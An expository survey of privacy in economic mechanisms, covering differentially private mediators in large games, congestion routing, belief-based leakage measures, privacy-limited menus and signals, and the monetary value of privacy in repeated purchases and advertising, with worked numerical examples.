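The mechanism designed by Kearns and colleagues is a mediator, which can collect reports and suggest actions but cannot make payments or force anyone to act. It is meant to help players coordinate as well as if they knew one another's types. Their paper shows with an example that a mediator can fail if it simply asks for everyone's type, computes an equilibrium for those types and tells each player their part in it.

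Suppose 101 people must choose between the beach and the mountains. All of them enjoy company, but 51 prefer the mountains and 50 the beach. Everyone going to the same place is an equilibrium, whichever place it is, because nobody wants to be alone at the other. The mediator follows a perverse but permissible rule and sends everyone to the place that the minority prefers. The mountain lovers go to the beach, where each has a payoff of 5. If one mountain lover declines to use the mediator, the remaining reports are tied at 50 each, and the rule sends everyone to the mountains. The person who opted out joins them for a payoff of 10. Each player's choice of action hardly affects anyone else in this game, but one report can change the advice to everybody, and joint differential privacy rules out such large changes.

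The game must be large, meaning that one player's action can change any other player's payoff only slightly, typically by about 1/n with n players. There is no limit on how much a player's action can affect their own payoff. The mediator computes an approximate correlated equilibrium, a random plan in which each player learns only their own part and can gain at most a small amount α by departing from it while the others follow theirs.

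Kearns and colleagues prove that, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, opting in and following the mediator's advice is an equilibrium up to an error of ε + δ + α. By the definition of the correlated equilibrium, a player who opts in but deviates from the advice gains at most α. A player who opts out would also gain at most α if the advice to the others stayed the same. Opting out can change that advice, but joint differential privacy limits the gain from this change to ε + δ. If ε = 0.03, α = 0.02 and δ is negligible, no player can gain more than 0.05 by opting out or deviating from the advice. The result holds for every combination of types, so it does not depend on a prior.

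To find the equilibrium, the mediator simulates many rounds of play. In each round, it calculates how well each action would have done for each player against the others' current strategies, and adds Laplace noise to the results. It then shifts each simulated player towards the actions that seem to have done better, using a learning rule that leaves players with little regret. The average play over all the rounds is approximately a correlated equilibrium. One player's type affects the others only through the noisy results, and only slightly because the game is large. More rounds bring the play closer to equilibrium, but each player's type then affects the others more often, so the mediator has to add more noise.

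This trade-off determines how fast the error falls as the number of players, n, grows. With a fixed number of actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, α is about 1/(ε√n). The sum of ε and α is smallest when both are about n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes sixteen times as many players. The value of n^(−1/4) is 0.1 for 10,000 players and 0.01 for 100 million.

*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) proves limits on what any such mediator can achieve. For games in general, no private algorithm can compute equilibria with an error far below 1/√(n log n). It can also be impossible for a mediator to achieve an exact equilibrium, because a player may gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one player wants to go to a favourite place and slightly prefers to be alone there, while a second player slightly prefers to join the first. In the only exact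 equilibrium, both go to the first player's favourite place. The first player would therefore name the wrong place so that the mediator sends the second player there.

### Routing drivers who may lie

The 2012 mediator lets players opt out but assumes that those who participate cannot lie about their types. This is reasonable if the mediator can check types, as a hospital can check blood types for organ matching, but a navigation app cannot verify where a driver wants to go. In a correlated equilibrium, the advice a player receives also reveals something about what the others have been told, and a false report might produce advice that reveals more. Joint differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits only how much a player's report affects the messages to the other players.

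*Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (Rogers and Roth, 2013) removes the limitation for congestion games, in which the cost of using a road or other resource depends on how many players use it. The mediator computes an approximate Nash equilibrium and gives each driver a definite route, so even a driver who knew all the other routes could gain very little by switching. Lying about a destination can hardly change the other drivers' routes either, so it is an approximate equilibrium for drivers to report their true destinations and follow the advice.

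The mediator first gives each simulated driver a route with as few roads as possible. It then goes through the drivers in turn, using noisy counts of the cars on each road, and moves a driver to another route if this would cut the cost by more than a set amount. Because one car has little effect on traffic, a driver who has just moved has no reason to move again until many others have moved. This limits how often any driver appears in the counts, and therefore how much noise the counts need. Each driver's final route depends only on that driver's own destination and the noisy counts. Since the counts are differentially private, the list of routes is jointly differentially private.

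Drivers may benefit considerably if they can reach this equilibrium. When delays rise linearly with traffic, the total delay in an equilibrium where everyone knows everyone's destination is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. Rogers and Roth cite a result by the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden that no such limit exists for Bayesian equilibria, where drivers have only beliefs about one another's destinations, if those destinations are correlated.

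The guarantee improves slowly, however, as the number of drivers n grows. When one car's effect on delays is about 1/n, the error is on the order of L · (m · log^(5/2) n / n)^(1/4), where m is the number of roads and L is the number of roads in the longest route. With 100 roads and a million drivers, and taking the unstated constant to be 1, the error is about half the longest delay a driver could face. With a billion drivers it is still 12%. This is a worst-case bound, and drivers may have much less to gain from lying in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee honest reports in a real city.

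Later researchers have used joint differential privacy in other settings. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) cites applications to charging electric vehicles and to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The 2025 paper on aggregative optimization applies joint differential privacy to agents who jointly solve a problem in which each agent's costs depend on a total that all of them contribute to. It finds that agents have less to gain from a false report when ε is smaller.

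Rogers and Roth place their work among research that uses differential privacy as a tool, independently of privacy concerns. Drivers get some privacy as a by-product, since other drivers can infer little about their destinations from the routes the mediator suggests. But the mediator receives every destination, and joint differential privacy does not limit what it can learn from them.

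## The view that privacy loss is a change in an observer's beliefs

Posterior-based measures can count what a navigation app learns from its drivers' reports as a loss of privacy, because they can start from any observer's beliefs, including those of the organiser who collects the reports.

### Why the starting point matters

Eilat, Eliaz and Mu (2021) argue in *Bayesian privacy* that loss of privacy depends on what others already know. A man whose criminal conviction is public knowledge loses no privacy when he discloses it. The head of a listed company who reveals their wealth gives away less than most people would, because some information about their income is already public. An online radio station knows a listener's taste in music before the listener buys anything, so a purchase reduces the listener's privacy only by what it adds to that knowledge.

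A measure without a prior cannot distinguish revealing a secret from repeating what the observer already knew. A truthful answer to a question about convictions has an infinite ε, whether the conviction was widely reported or secret. If the conviction was already public, this greatly overstates the privacy loss.

Eilat and colleagues also question whose knowledge differential privacy limits when designers apply it to a mechanism's outcome. An outsider may learn almost nothing about any one bidder from the price in an auction, but the auctioneer has seen every bid. Local differential privacy limits what a collector learns, but it too does not account for what the collector already knew.

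Their remaining argument is that regulators rarely know how a firm will use its data. Cambridge Analytica, for instance, harvested the data of millions of Facebook users and used it for political advertising. A measure based on beliefs needs a prior, but not a forecast of what somebody will do with the information.

### Measuring a change in belief

There are several ways to measure a change in belief. The values below compare them for randomized response with a truth probability of 0.75, using natural logarithms.

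Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, work with odds. Their mechanism M satisfies ν-inferential privacy for person a if, for any two values z₁ and z₀ of that person's data and every set S of outputs that can occur,

Pr[xₐ = z₁ | M(x) ∈ S] / Pr[xₐ = z₀ | M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ν · Pr[xₐ = z₁] / Pr[xₐ = z₀]

When ν = 0, this is Dalenius's goal that the observer learns nothing about the person, and larger values of ν relax it. The prior covers whole databases, so it includes the observer's beliefs about links between people's records. If the observer treats the records as independent, ν equals ε, but ν can be larger if the records are correlated. A single respondent's "yes" triples the observer's odds that the respondent evaded taxes, so ν = ln 3, or about 1.10.

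Eilat and colleagues use relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ posterior(θ) · ln(posterior(θ) / prior(θ))

The sum runs over the possible types θ and is zero only if the observer's beliefs have not changed. With a prior of one half, a "yes" raises the observer's belief to 0.75, and the relative entropy is 0.75 · ln 1.5 + 0.25 · ln 0.5, or about 0.131. A "no" gives the same figure. Mutual information is the average relative entropy over all outputs, weighted by each output's probability, so here it is also 0.131.

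Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, ask instead how much an output helps somebody to guess. Their measure, maximal leakage, has a simple form when there are finitely many types and outputs:

maximal leakage = ln Σ max Pr[y | θ]

For each output y, one finds its highest probability under any type, then adds these probabilities. In the survey the sum is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.405. With a prior of one half, the answer raises an observer's chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 0.75, a factor of 1.5.

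If only one person in a hundred evades tax, the survey answer does not help an observer guess whether a given person does, since "not an evader" remains the best guess either way. But maximal leakage covers guesses about any function of the secret, even a partly random one. Suppose every evader has the number 1 and everybody else has a random number from 2 to 100. An observer guesses a person's number correctly with probability 0.01 without the survey answer and 0.015 with it, which is again a factor of 1.5.

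*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) applies the idea to one output at a time. The measure is then the logarithm of the largest ratio of posterior to prior probability across all types.

| Measure | Prior 0.50 | Prior 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential privacy, ν | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Relative entropy after a "yes" | 0.131 | 0.013 |
| Relative entropy after a "no" | 0.131 | 0.003 |
| Mutual information | 0.131 | 0.005 |
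| Maximal leakage | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Pointwise maximal leakage after a "yes" | 0.405 | 1.08 |

For a single respondent, ν and maximal leakage do not depend on how common evasion is. The other measures do, but in opposite directions. Pointwise maximal leakage after a "yes" is higher when evasion is rare, because it depends only on the largest ratio. Relative entropy is lower, because it weights each ratio by the posterior, which is still only 0.029 for evasion. After a "yes", it is a tenth of its value at a prior of one half. People who agree that privacy is about beliefs can therefore still disagree about whether it is a serious loss when a false suspicion grows from negligible to small.

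They also have to choose between an average and a worst case. Suppose a secret has 1,000 equally likely values, and a faulty system publishes it with probability 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. The mutual information, which averages over outputs, is only 0.07, about half that of the survey, but the relative entropy for a person whose secret is published is 6.9. *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) argues for measuring each output separately because averaging may not protect people well enough in critical applications. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) changes the assumed attack, allowing the attacker to guess repeatedly, and measures how much the output reduces the number of guesses needed.

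### A seller who learns from what people buy

Eilat and colleagues apply relative entropy to Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen's standard 1978 model of a monopolist. The seller offers a menu of items that differ in quality and price. A buyer of type θ who gets quality q at price p has a payoff of θq − p, so θ is the most the buyer would pay for each unit of quality. The seller knows the distribution of types but not the individual buyer's type, and each extra unit of quality costs more to produce than the last.

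Without a privacy rule, and under the usual assumptions about the distribution, the best menu leads every type to choose a different item. The seller then learns each buyer's exact type from the purchase. Types vary continuously, so the relative entropy is infinite.

Now suppose that a regulator limits the privacy loss of the seller's menu to κ. The seller knows how each type of buyer behaves in equilibrium and forms a posterior from the buyer's choice. The menu's privacy loss is the largest relative entropy that any choice can produce.

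1. If two options lead to the same quality and price, the seller can merge them without changing anybody's payoff. The new posterior is an average of the two old ones, and its relative entropy is no greater than the larger of theirs.
2. Buyers with higher types gain more from extra quality. If two types both choose an item, every type between them does so too, which means that each item serves an interval of types. Only a buyer on the border between two intervals is indifferent between items.
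3. Let s be the share of buyers whose types lie in an item's interval. When a buyer chooses that item, the seller rules out all other types and scales up the probabilities of the remaining ones by 1/s.
4. The ratio of posterior to prior is therefore 1/s throughout the interval, and the relative entropy is ln(1/s).

The menu respects the limit exactly when ln(1/s) ≤ κ for every item, or

s ≥ e^−κ

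At κ = 1, each item must attract at least 37% of buyers, so the menu can have at most two items. At κ = ln 4 (about 1.39), each item must attract at least 25%. Below κ = ln 2 (about 0.69), each item would need more than half of all buyers, so the seller can offer only one.

The regulator could check such a rule from sales records, without knowing the prior or the buyers' strategies. Eilat and colleagues compare it to the US government's practice of publishing statistics only for groups above a minimum size. The result does not depend much on the choice of relative entropy, since a broad family of similar measures also leads to a minimum share, though at a different level.

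The check requires that the seller cannot tell buyers apart beforehand. Suppose that 90% of buyers in one town choose an item and 10% do so in another town of the same size. The item has half of all sales, which suggests a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. But a seller who knows where each buyer lives has a separate prior for each town, and the loss for a buyer in the second town who chooses the item is ln 10, or 2.30. The regulator would have to apply the minimum share within every group the seller can distinguish.

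### What the limit does to prices and welfare

Eilat and colleagues fully solve the model when types are spread evenly over a range, the highest type is at most twice the lowest, and quality q costs q²/2 to produce. If κ lies between ln N and ln(N + 1), the best menu has N items, each serving an equal share of buyers. Raising κ within those limits does not change the menu, because the seller still cannot add another item.

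When buyers' types lie between 1 and 2, a seller with one item offers quality 1 at a price of 1. With two items, the seller offers quality 0.5 at a price of 0.5 and quality 1.5 at a price of 2, and buyers with types above 1.5 choose the better one. The formulas in *Bayesian privacy* give the following averages per buyer.

| Limit κ | Items on the menu | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
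| Below 0.69 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.69 to 1.10 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1.10 to 1.39 | 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| No limit | One for each type | 0.667 | 0.333 |

In this example the limit only moves money between the seller and the buyers, since the total is always 1. With only two items, the seller already earns 94% of the profit available without a privacy rule. The buyers do not value privacy, but they gain from the rule because a seller who wants to charge enthusiasts more has to make the cheap item worse so that enthusiasts will not choose it.

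The general results compare the two extremes, a single item for everybody and no limit. They hold when the seller wants to serve every type and the number of buyers at a given type, relative to the number above it, rises with the type. If marginal cost also rises with quality at a constant or increasing rate, buyers do best with a single item and worst with no limit. The effect on total welfare depends on the distribution of types. With quadratic costs, total welfare is highest with a single item if high types are more common than low ones, and with no limit if low types are more common. In the second case, a regulator has to choose between buyers' welfare and total welfare.

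The limit need not protect all buyers equally. When costs are quadratic and the density of types rises smoothly enough, the intervals in the best menu contain a larger share of buyers towards the top. The seller then learns less about the buyers who care most about quality.

Eilat and colleagues also consider a looser rule that limits the average relative entropy instead of the largest. This average is the mutual information between the buyer's type and the buyer's choice. For a menu of intervals with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, the rule becomes

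−Σ sᵢ · ln sᵢ ≤ κ

Under the average rule, the seller can learn a lot about a few buyers if it learns little about the rest. At κ = 0.5, the strict rule allows only one item. The average rule allows two in the example above, bought by about 20% and 80% of buyers. Privacy loss is 1.61 for buyers in the small group and 0.22 for the others, which averages 0.5, and the seller's profit rises from 0.50 to 0.58. Profit is the same whether the small group has the highest types or the lowest. The seller always uses the whole allowance under this rule, because splitting off another small group is always profitable.

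### Signals that reveal nothing about a protected fact

A legislator may want an observer to learn nothing about certain facts. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or age. Even if these facts are deleted from a loan application, a lender can still infer something about an applicant's race from their postcode.

In *Privacy-Preserving Signals*, Strack and Yang (2024) call an output (a "signal" in economics) privacy-preserving if seeing it does not change an observer's beliefs about protected facts. That is, whatever the signal's value, the posterior probability of every protected event equals the prior. Such a signal may reveal any amount of other information.

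Their main method is to report a person's rank within their own group. Suppose a bank's applicants come equally from two groups. In group A, the risk of default is spread evenly from 0% to 20%, and in group B from 10% to 30%. Telling the bank an applicant's exact risk would often reveal the group, since only group A has risks below 10%. Telling the bank that an applicant is in the middle of their group reveals nothing about which group it is, because both groups have the same proportion of people at each rank. The bank can still work out that the risk is 10% or 20% with equal probability, and use an estimate of 15%.

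Strack and Yang prove that every privacy-preserving signal is a reordered version of this ranking, perhaps with added noise. The designer may shuffle the ranks differently in each group, as long as they stay evenly spread. If the bank cares only about the expected risk, the original ranking is the best signal. Strack and Yang also allow a weaker requirement, that the signal be independent of the protected fact only among people with the same credit history. A bank could then use credit histories even if they are correlated with race.

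*Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) solves a related problem, in which someone writing a reference knows whether an applicant is qualified and wants to tell the employer as much as possible about this without revealing anything about the applicant's age. Suppose there are 400 qualified applicants, of whom 300 are older and 100 younger, and 400 unqualified ones, of whom 100 are older and 300 younger. An honest reference about qualifications would act like randomized response about age, moving the employer's belief that the applicant is older from 50% to 75% if the applicant is qualified and to 25% if not.

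The best solution treats applicants differently depending on whether they fit the pattern. The writer always tells the truth about younger qualified applicants and older unqualified ones. For everyone else, the writer tells the truth with probability 1/3 and otherwise sends a neutral letter.

| Letter | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| "Qualified" | 100 | 100 |
| "Unqualified" | 100 | 100 |
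| Neutral | 200 | 200 |

Each letter leaves the employer's belief about age at 50%, but half of the letters are now useless. If the attribute matches the qualification with probability r, where r is at least one half, the writer can reveal the qualification in a fraction 2(1 − r) of cases. He and colleagues prove that when there are two possible qualifications, this solution is best for every employer, whatever the decision. With three or more, different employers may prefer different solutions. The requirement is the same as statistical parity, a common definition of fairness for algorithms, under which every group must receive each recommendation equally often.

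The protection lasts only as long as the employer knows nothing else. Among applicants with a neutral letter, all 200 older ones are qualified and none of the 200 younger ones are. An employer who hires somebody with a neutral letter and finds them qualified knows they belong to the older group. As in Dwork and Naor's construction, two pieces of information together reveal the secret. A guarantee that beliefs do not change therefore holds only for an observer with a particular prior.

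He and colleagues also consider groups of agents who each receive a signal about a shared unknown, such as the state of a market. They call the information "private private" if no agent's signal reveals anything about another's. Such information does not protect agents from whoever designs the signals. *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* (2026) constructs independent signals for bidders in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. With these signals, the item goes to the bidder who values it most, but the seller captures the entire gain from trade.

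### Allowing a small change in beliefs

Since this rule makes half of all references useless, it is natural to ask how much a small leak would help. *Inferentially-Private Private Information* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces exact independence with a limit ν on the change in odds. In one example, a company must report whether its earnings were good without revealing its business strategy. The paper gives the most informative signal in closed form for cases where the reported fact and the secret each have two possible values.

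A limit of ν = ln 3 would let the reference writer be completely honest, because a truthful letter changes the odds on the applicant's age by a factor of 3. Wang and colleagues find that a limit of about 1 can double the value of the signal to a decision maker under common measures of value. They also prove that, for any limit above zero, the gain over perfect privacy can be arbitrarily large. The cases that show this are specially chosen, so they do not show that a small relaxation usually helps that much.

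Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, give a method that covers inferential privacy, Bayesian privacy and differential privacy. They start with the set of beliefs about the protected fact that a regulator allows. The designer first releases as much about that fact as the regulator allows, while revealing as little as possible about anything else. The designer then adds a signal like Strack and Yang's, which leaves the updated beliefs about the protected fact unchanged.

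Under inferential privacy, each of the most revealing permitted outputs divides the possible secrets into two sets and raises the odds of every secret in one set, relative to every secret in the other, by a factor of exactly e^ν. Randomized response does this with two secrets. Xu and Zhao do not have a method for finding the most revealing outputs under every rule a regulator might choose.

### Whose prior, and which equilibrium?

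Anyone who measures privacy by an observer's beliefs has to specify a prior, and the choice of prior can matter more than the choice of mechanism. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* treats the prior as a modelling assumption and holds it fixed. It contrasts this approach with a 2026 proposal by Bon and colleagues, which imposes a limit that must hold for every prior in a chosen family. Pufferfish privacy, an older definition, does the same for likelihood ratios. A larger family protects against more kinds of observer but makes it harder to release useful outputs. If the family contains every possible prior, Dwork and Naor's impossibility theorem applies.

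The measured loss also depends on the date of the prior. Suppose a platform may learn at most ln 2 from each purchase, and each purchase tells it which half of the remaining types a customer belongs to. Every purchase stays within the limit if the platform's latest beliefs serve as the prior. After ten purchases, however, the platform has narrowed the customer down to one type in 1,024, and the loss measured from the original prior is about 6.9. Unless a regulator fixes the date of the prior, the principle that people lose nothing by revealing what is already known can therefore permit a gradual loss of almost all their privacy.

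The loss also depends on how people play. Eilat and colleagues define it for a mechanism together with one of its equilibria, because the seller cannot interpret a choice without knowing which types make it. Suppose there are two equally likely types of customer, and a form includes a box that has no effect on what they get. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, in the equilibrium where only one type ticks the box, and zero in the equilibrium where everybody leaves it blank. This ambiguity does not arise in the monopolist's problem, because buyers are indifferent only between options with the same quality and price, and the seller gains nothing by offering such duplicates. In a game with several different equilibria, a regulator who knew the rules and the prior would still have to predict the players' behaviour before calculating their privacy loss.

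## The view that privacy loss is the harm done in later dealings

A regulator who has to predict how people will play could also predict what the observer will do with the information. Many people mind being known mainly because of consequences such as a higher price, a refused loan or a lost job. On this view, a change in the observer's beliefs does not by itself harm the person observed. The value of privacy is the difference between what that person gets in later dealings if the observer lacks the information and what they get if the observer has it. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2015), in *The Utilitarian Implications of Privacy Protections*, describe this as the usual approach in economics, whereas computer scientists and lawyers tend to treat privacy as valuable in itself.

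Deriving the value of privacy from later play can reverse the results of posterior-based measures. Suppose a lender approves anyone it believes is at least 50% likely to repay. Evidence that lowers its belief about an applicant from 0.90 to 0.60 does the applicant no harm, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 means the loan is refused. Yet by relative entropy, the first change is a much larger loss. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 also counts as a loss, although it gets the applicant the loan. The drawback of this approach is that it requires a model of the later dealings, which Eilat and colleagues designed their measure to avoid.

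### Buyers who can hide a purchase

Economists have studied later dealings most closely in markets where people buy repeatedly, since each purchase shows that the buyer was willing to pay the price. Taylor (2004), in *Consumer privacy and the market for customer information*, compares a rule that keeps online shops' customer lists confidential with one that lets a shop sell its list to a second firm, which uses it to charge people different prices. The better rule depends largely on whether customers expect the list to be sold and how strongly demand responds to price. Customers who expect this may hold back from the first purchase. Cummings and colleagues summarise Taylor's surprising finding that strategic customers may prefer their purchases to be public, while strategic sellers may prefer to commit to keeping them private.

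*Who Benefits From Online Privacy?*, by Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, lets customers choose whether to stay anonymous. A single seller offers a good in each of two periods, and each customer values it equally in both. Anyone who buys in the first period can stay anonymous at a cost c, for instance by blocking cookies or renting a postal box. In the second period, the seller sets one price for customers it recognises and another for everybody else. It cannot commit to these prices in advance.

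Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, production is free and both periods matter equally. If nobody can hide, the seller charges known customers 0.60 in the second period and everyone else 0.30. Customers foresee this, so the seller has to cut the first-period price to 0.30 to attract them. Somebody who values the good at exactly 0.60 then gains a total of 0.30 whether they buy at once or wait, and people with lower values wait. If hiding is free, every first-period buyer hides, and the seller charges everybody 0.50 in both periods.

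The formulas in *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?* give these results for four costs of hiding.

| Cost of hiding | First price | Later price, known customers | Later price, everyone else | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | nobody is known | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.461 | 0.278 |
| 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.449 | 0.347 |
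| 0.30 or more | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.450 | 0.325 |

The seller does best and buyers do worst when anonymity is free. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma for buyers. If everybody else stayed on record, one buyer who hid would save 0.30 in the second period. But when all buyers hide, the seller cannot offer newcomers a low price without also giving it to returning customers, so the price for anonymous buyers rises to 0.50.

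The seller gains because it would have liked to promise not to use purchase records, and customers make that promise credible by hiding. If the seller could commit to later prices, it would charge 0.50 throughout, whatever the cost of hiding. Buyers do best when hiding costs about 0.29. That is just high enough that nobody pays it, but low enough to limit how much more the seller can charge people it recognises. Conitzer and colleagues published a version of this work in 2012 as *Hide and Seek*.

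A later seller may use what the first seller learned about a buyer. Calzolari and Pavan (2006), in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting*, study a buyer who deals with two sellers in turn, and ask when the first seller would choose to tell the second nothing. This full privacy is best for the first seller if three conditions all hold: the first seller has no stake in the later trade, buyers who value one seller's goods highly tend to value the other's highly too, and preferences in the later trade are separable, so that the first trade does not change what the second is worth. If any condition fails, the first seller prefers to disclose in some cases, even without being paid. Disclosure sometimes makes both sellers and the buyer better off.

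These models measure the value of privacy in money. That value can be negative for buyers as a group even when each buyer would choose to hide. The models leave out any other reason for wanting privacy. Conitzer and colleagues note that their model excludes privacy's intrinsic value and accidental leaks, such as an employer seeing somebody's medical records.

### Belief as a stand-in for unknown later play

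People often worry about being known even when they cannot say who will use the information or how. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2014), in *Perception Games and Privacy*, handle such cases by making the agent's payoff depend directly on the observer's belief. An agent of type t who takes action a receives u(t, a, μ), where μ is the observer's posterior about the agent's type. The observer does nothing except form this belief. In one interpretation, the belief sums up everything that may matter in later dealings the agent cannot foresee. In another, the agent simply dislikes being known.

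The agent's best action depends on what the observer would believe after seeing each action, which depends on which types take that action. A perception equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each type's action is best given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the payoff changes continuously with the belief.

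They define two kinds of concern for privacy. An anonymity-seeking agent most prefers that the observer's belief stay at the prior. An identification-averse agent least prefers that the observer be certain of the agent's true type, but may be happy for the observer to be misled. Both differ from a concern for status, where everyone wants to be seen as the same admired type.

In the main example, Alice is equally likely to be on the political left or right and can read a left-wing or a right-wing blog. The blog that matches her views is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. She loses 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the observer's probability that she is on the left, so she loses 1 if she is completely exposed. There are three equilibria. In one, she reads the blog she likes and is exposed, for a payoff of 0. In the other two, called pooling equilibria, she reads the same blog whatever her views,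 because the observer would treat reading the other blog as proof that she shares its politics. Her payoff is then 1 if the blog matches her views and 0 if it doesn't.

Two theorems give the exact conditions under which all types can pool on one action. For identification-averse agents, there must be an action that every type would prefer, if it left the observer's belief at the prior, to taking any other action and being identified. If the matching blog were worth 2 to Alice, no such action would exist. A left-wing Alice would get 0 from pooling on the right-wing blog, but 2 − 1 = 1 from reading the left-wing blog and being identified. For anonymity-seeking agents, no type can have an alternative that it would prefer to the pooled action whatever the observer believed after either action.

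People who care about privacy may still reveal everything. Suppose 90% of readers do not mind being known and always read the blog they like. Even if every privacy-minded reader on the right chose the left-wing blog, at least nine in ten of its readers would be on the left. A privacy-minded Alice on the left would get at least 0 from reading it. If she switched to the right-wing blog, the observer would take her for a right-winger with probability at least 0.9. She would then lose at least 0.8 and also miss the blog she likes. So in the only equilibrium, everybody reads their favourite blog. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky prove a general version of this result and call it a "tyranny of the majority". They apply it to Mark Zuckerberg, who defended more public default settings on Facebook by saying that people had become comfortable with sharing. The same sharing could occur if a minority still cared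 about privacy but had nothing to gain from sharing less.

Hiding actions from the observer can never hurt a single anonymity-seeking agent, because the observer keeps the belief the agent likes best and the agent can choose any action freely. With two players, it can hurt both. In one of Gradwohl and Smorodinsky's examples, each player is equally likely to be a type that benefits from cooperating or a type that is tempted to defect. If actions are hidden, the tempted types defect, and every type has an expected payoff of 2.5. If actions are visible and being recognised as a tempted type lowers a player's payoff by slightly more than 1, there is an equilibrium in which everybody cooperates, and the cooperative types get 5 and the tempted types 3. Defecting would raise a tempted player's payoff from 3 to 4, but the player would lose more than that by being recognised.

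In some games, people who dislike being known add noise to their own actions. *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest* (Elzayn and Schutzman, 2019) studies players who each have a private clue about an unknown quantity. They want their guesses to be close to both the truth and the average guess, but they are worse off if an observer can infer their clue accurately. In one equilibrium, they play as they would without this concern and then add random noise. The noise makes it harder for players to coordinate and makes the average guess less informative about the truth. It does not provide differential privacy for any finite ε, because the clues are unbounded and two clues can always be far enough apart for the noisy guesses to distinguish them. These players want to make the observer's estimate of their clue less accurate, and they don't mind if the observer can see that the clue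 is unusual.

### An advertiser who sees a noisy purchase record

Cummings and colleagues return to later dealings that everyone understands, and make the amount of privacy adjustable. As in the coupon game, nobody cares about privacy for its own sake. A consumer with a private value v for a good decides whether to buy it at the seller's price, and an advertiser sees the decision through randomized response. If the record is correct with probability q, then

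ε = ln(q / (1 − q))

The advertiser, who does not see the price, wants to know whether the consumer is a high or a low type, for instance a good or a bad credit risk. Consumers with higher values are more likely to be high types. The advertiser wants to show high types a better offer, such as a credit card with a low interest rate, and low types a worse one, but all consumers prefer the better offer. The advertiser shows the better offer if the posterior probability of a high type exceeds a threshold, which depends on what each kind of match is worth to the advertiser.

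There are three possible kinds of equilibrium, in which the advertiser shows everybody the better offer, shows everybody the worse one, or uses the record to choose each person's offer. In the first two, a purchase does not affect the later offer, so people buy whenever their value is above the price. In the third, people also buy to get the better offer.

In the paper's main example, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of being a high type equals v, and the better offer is worth 1 more to the consumer than the worse one. When the record decides the offer, buying raises the chance of the better offer from 1 − q to q. A consumer therefore buys if v − p + (2q − 1) is at least 0, where p is the price. The seller's profit is

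p · (2q − p)

which is greatest at p = q. Consumers with values above 1 − q then buy, so the share who buy is also q. More accurate records lead to a higher price and more sales at the same time, because people are partly paying to look like high types.

At q = 0.75, the quarter of consumers with the lowest values do not buy. The average value is 0.625 among buyers and 0.125 among the rest. A "bought" record comes from an actual buyer with probability 0.9, so the advertiser's belief that the consumer is a high type is 0.9 · 0.625 + 0.1 · 0.125 = 0.575. At q = 1, the price is 1 and everybody buys, even those who place no value on the good. The record is then perfectly accurate, but the advertiser learns nothing from it, and the belief equals the prior of 0.50.

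The table applies the same formulas to other values of q. The advertiser earns 1 for matching the offer to the type and 0 otherwise, so the threshold is 0.50. Mutual information between the record and the type is measured in nats.

| q | ε | Belief after "bought" | Belief after "not bought" | Mutual information | Advertiser's payoff | Buyers' surplus | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
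| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.546 | 0.450 | 0.005 | 0.548 | 0.580 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.019 | 0.594 | 0.531 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.571 | 0.350 | 0.021 | 0.596 | 0.520 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.544 | 0.300 | 0.018 | 0.572 | 0.505 | 0.81 |
| 1.00 | ∞ | 0.500 | no such record | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

Strengthening privacy from ε = 2.20 to ε = 1.39 makes the record less accurate, but it also means fewer low-value consumers buy. A purchase is then stronger evidence of the consumer's type, and this outweighs the loss of accuracy. Mutual information rises from 0.018 to 0.021 and the advertiser's payoff from 0.572 to 0.596. Both would have fallen if people's purchases had stayed the same. The belief after "bought" peaks at a q of about 0.74, the advertiser's payoff at about 0.79 and mutual information at about 0.82, so the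 advertiser does best with slightly more privacy than the level at which it would learn the most.

### Who gains from stronger privacy?

In this equilibrium, buyers' surplus is 1/2 + (1 − q)²/2, so every increase in privacy benefits buyers, and the seller loses. The 2015 paper stated that buyers do best at q = 1, which contradicts its own formulas. The revised version in Cummings's thesis, *The Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2017), corrects this.

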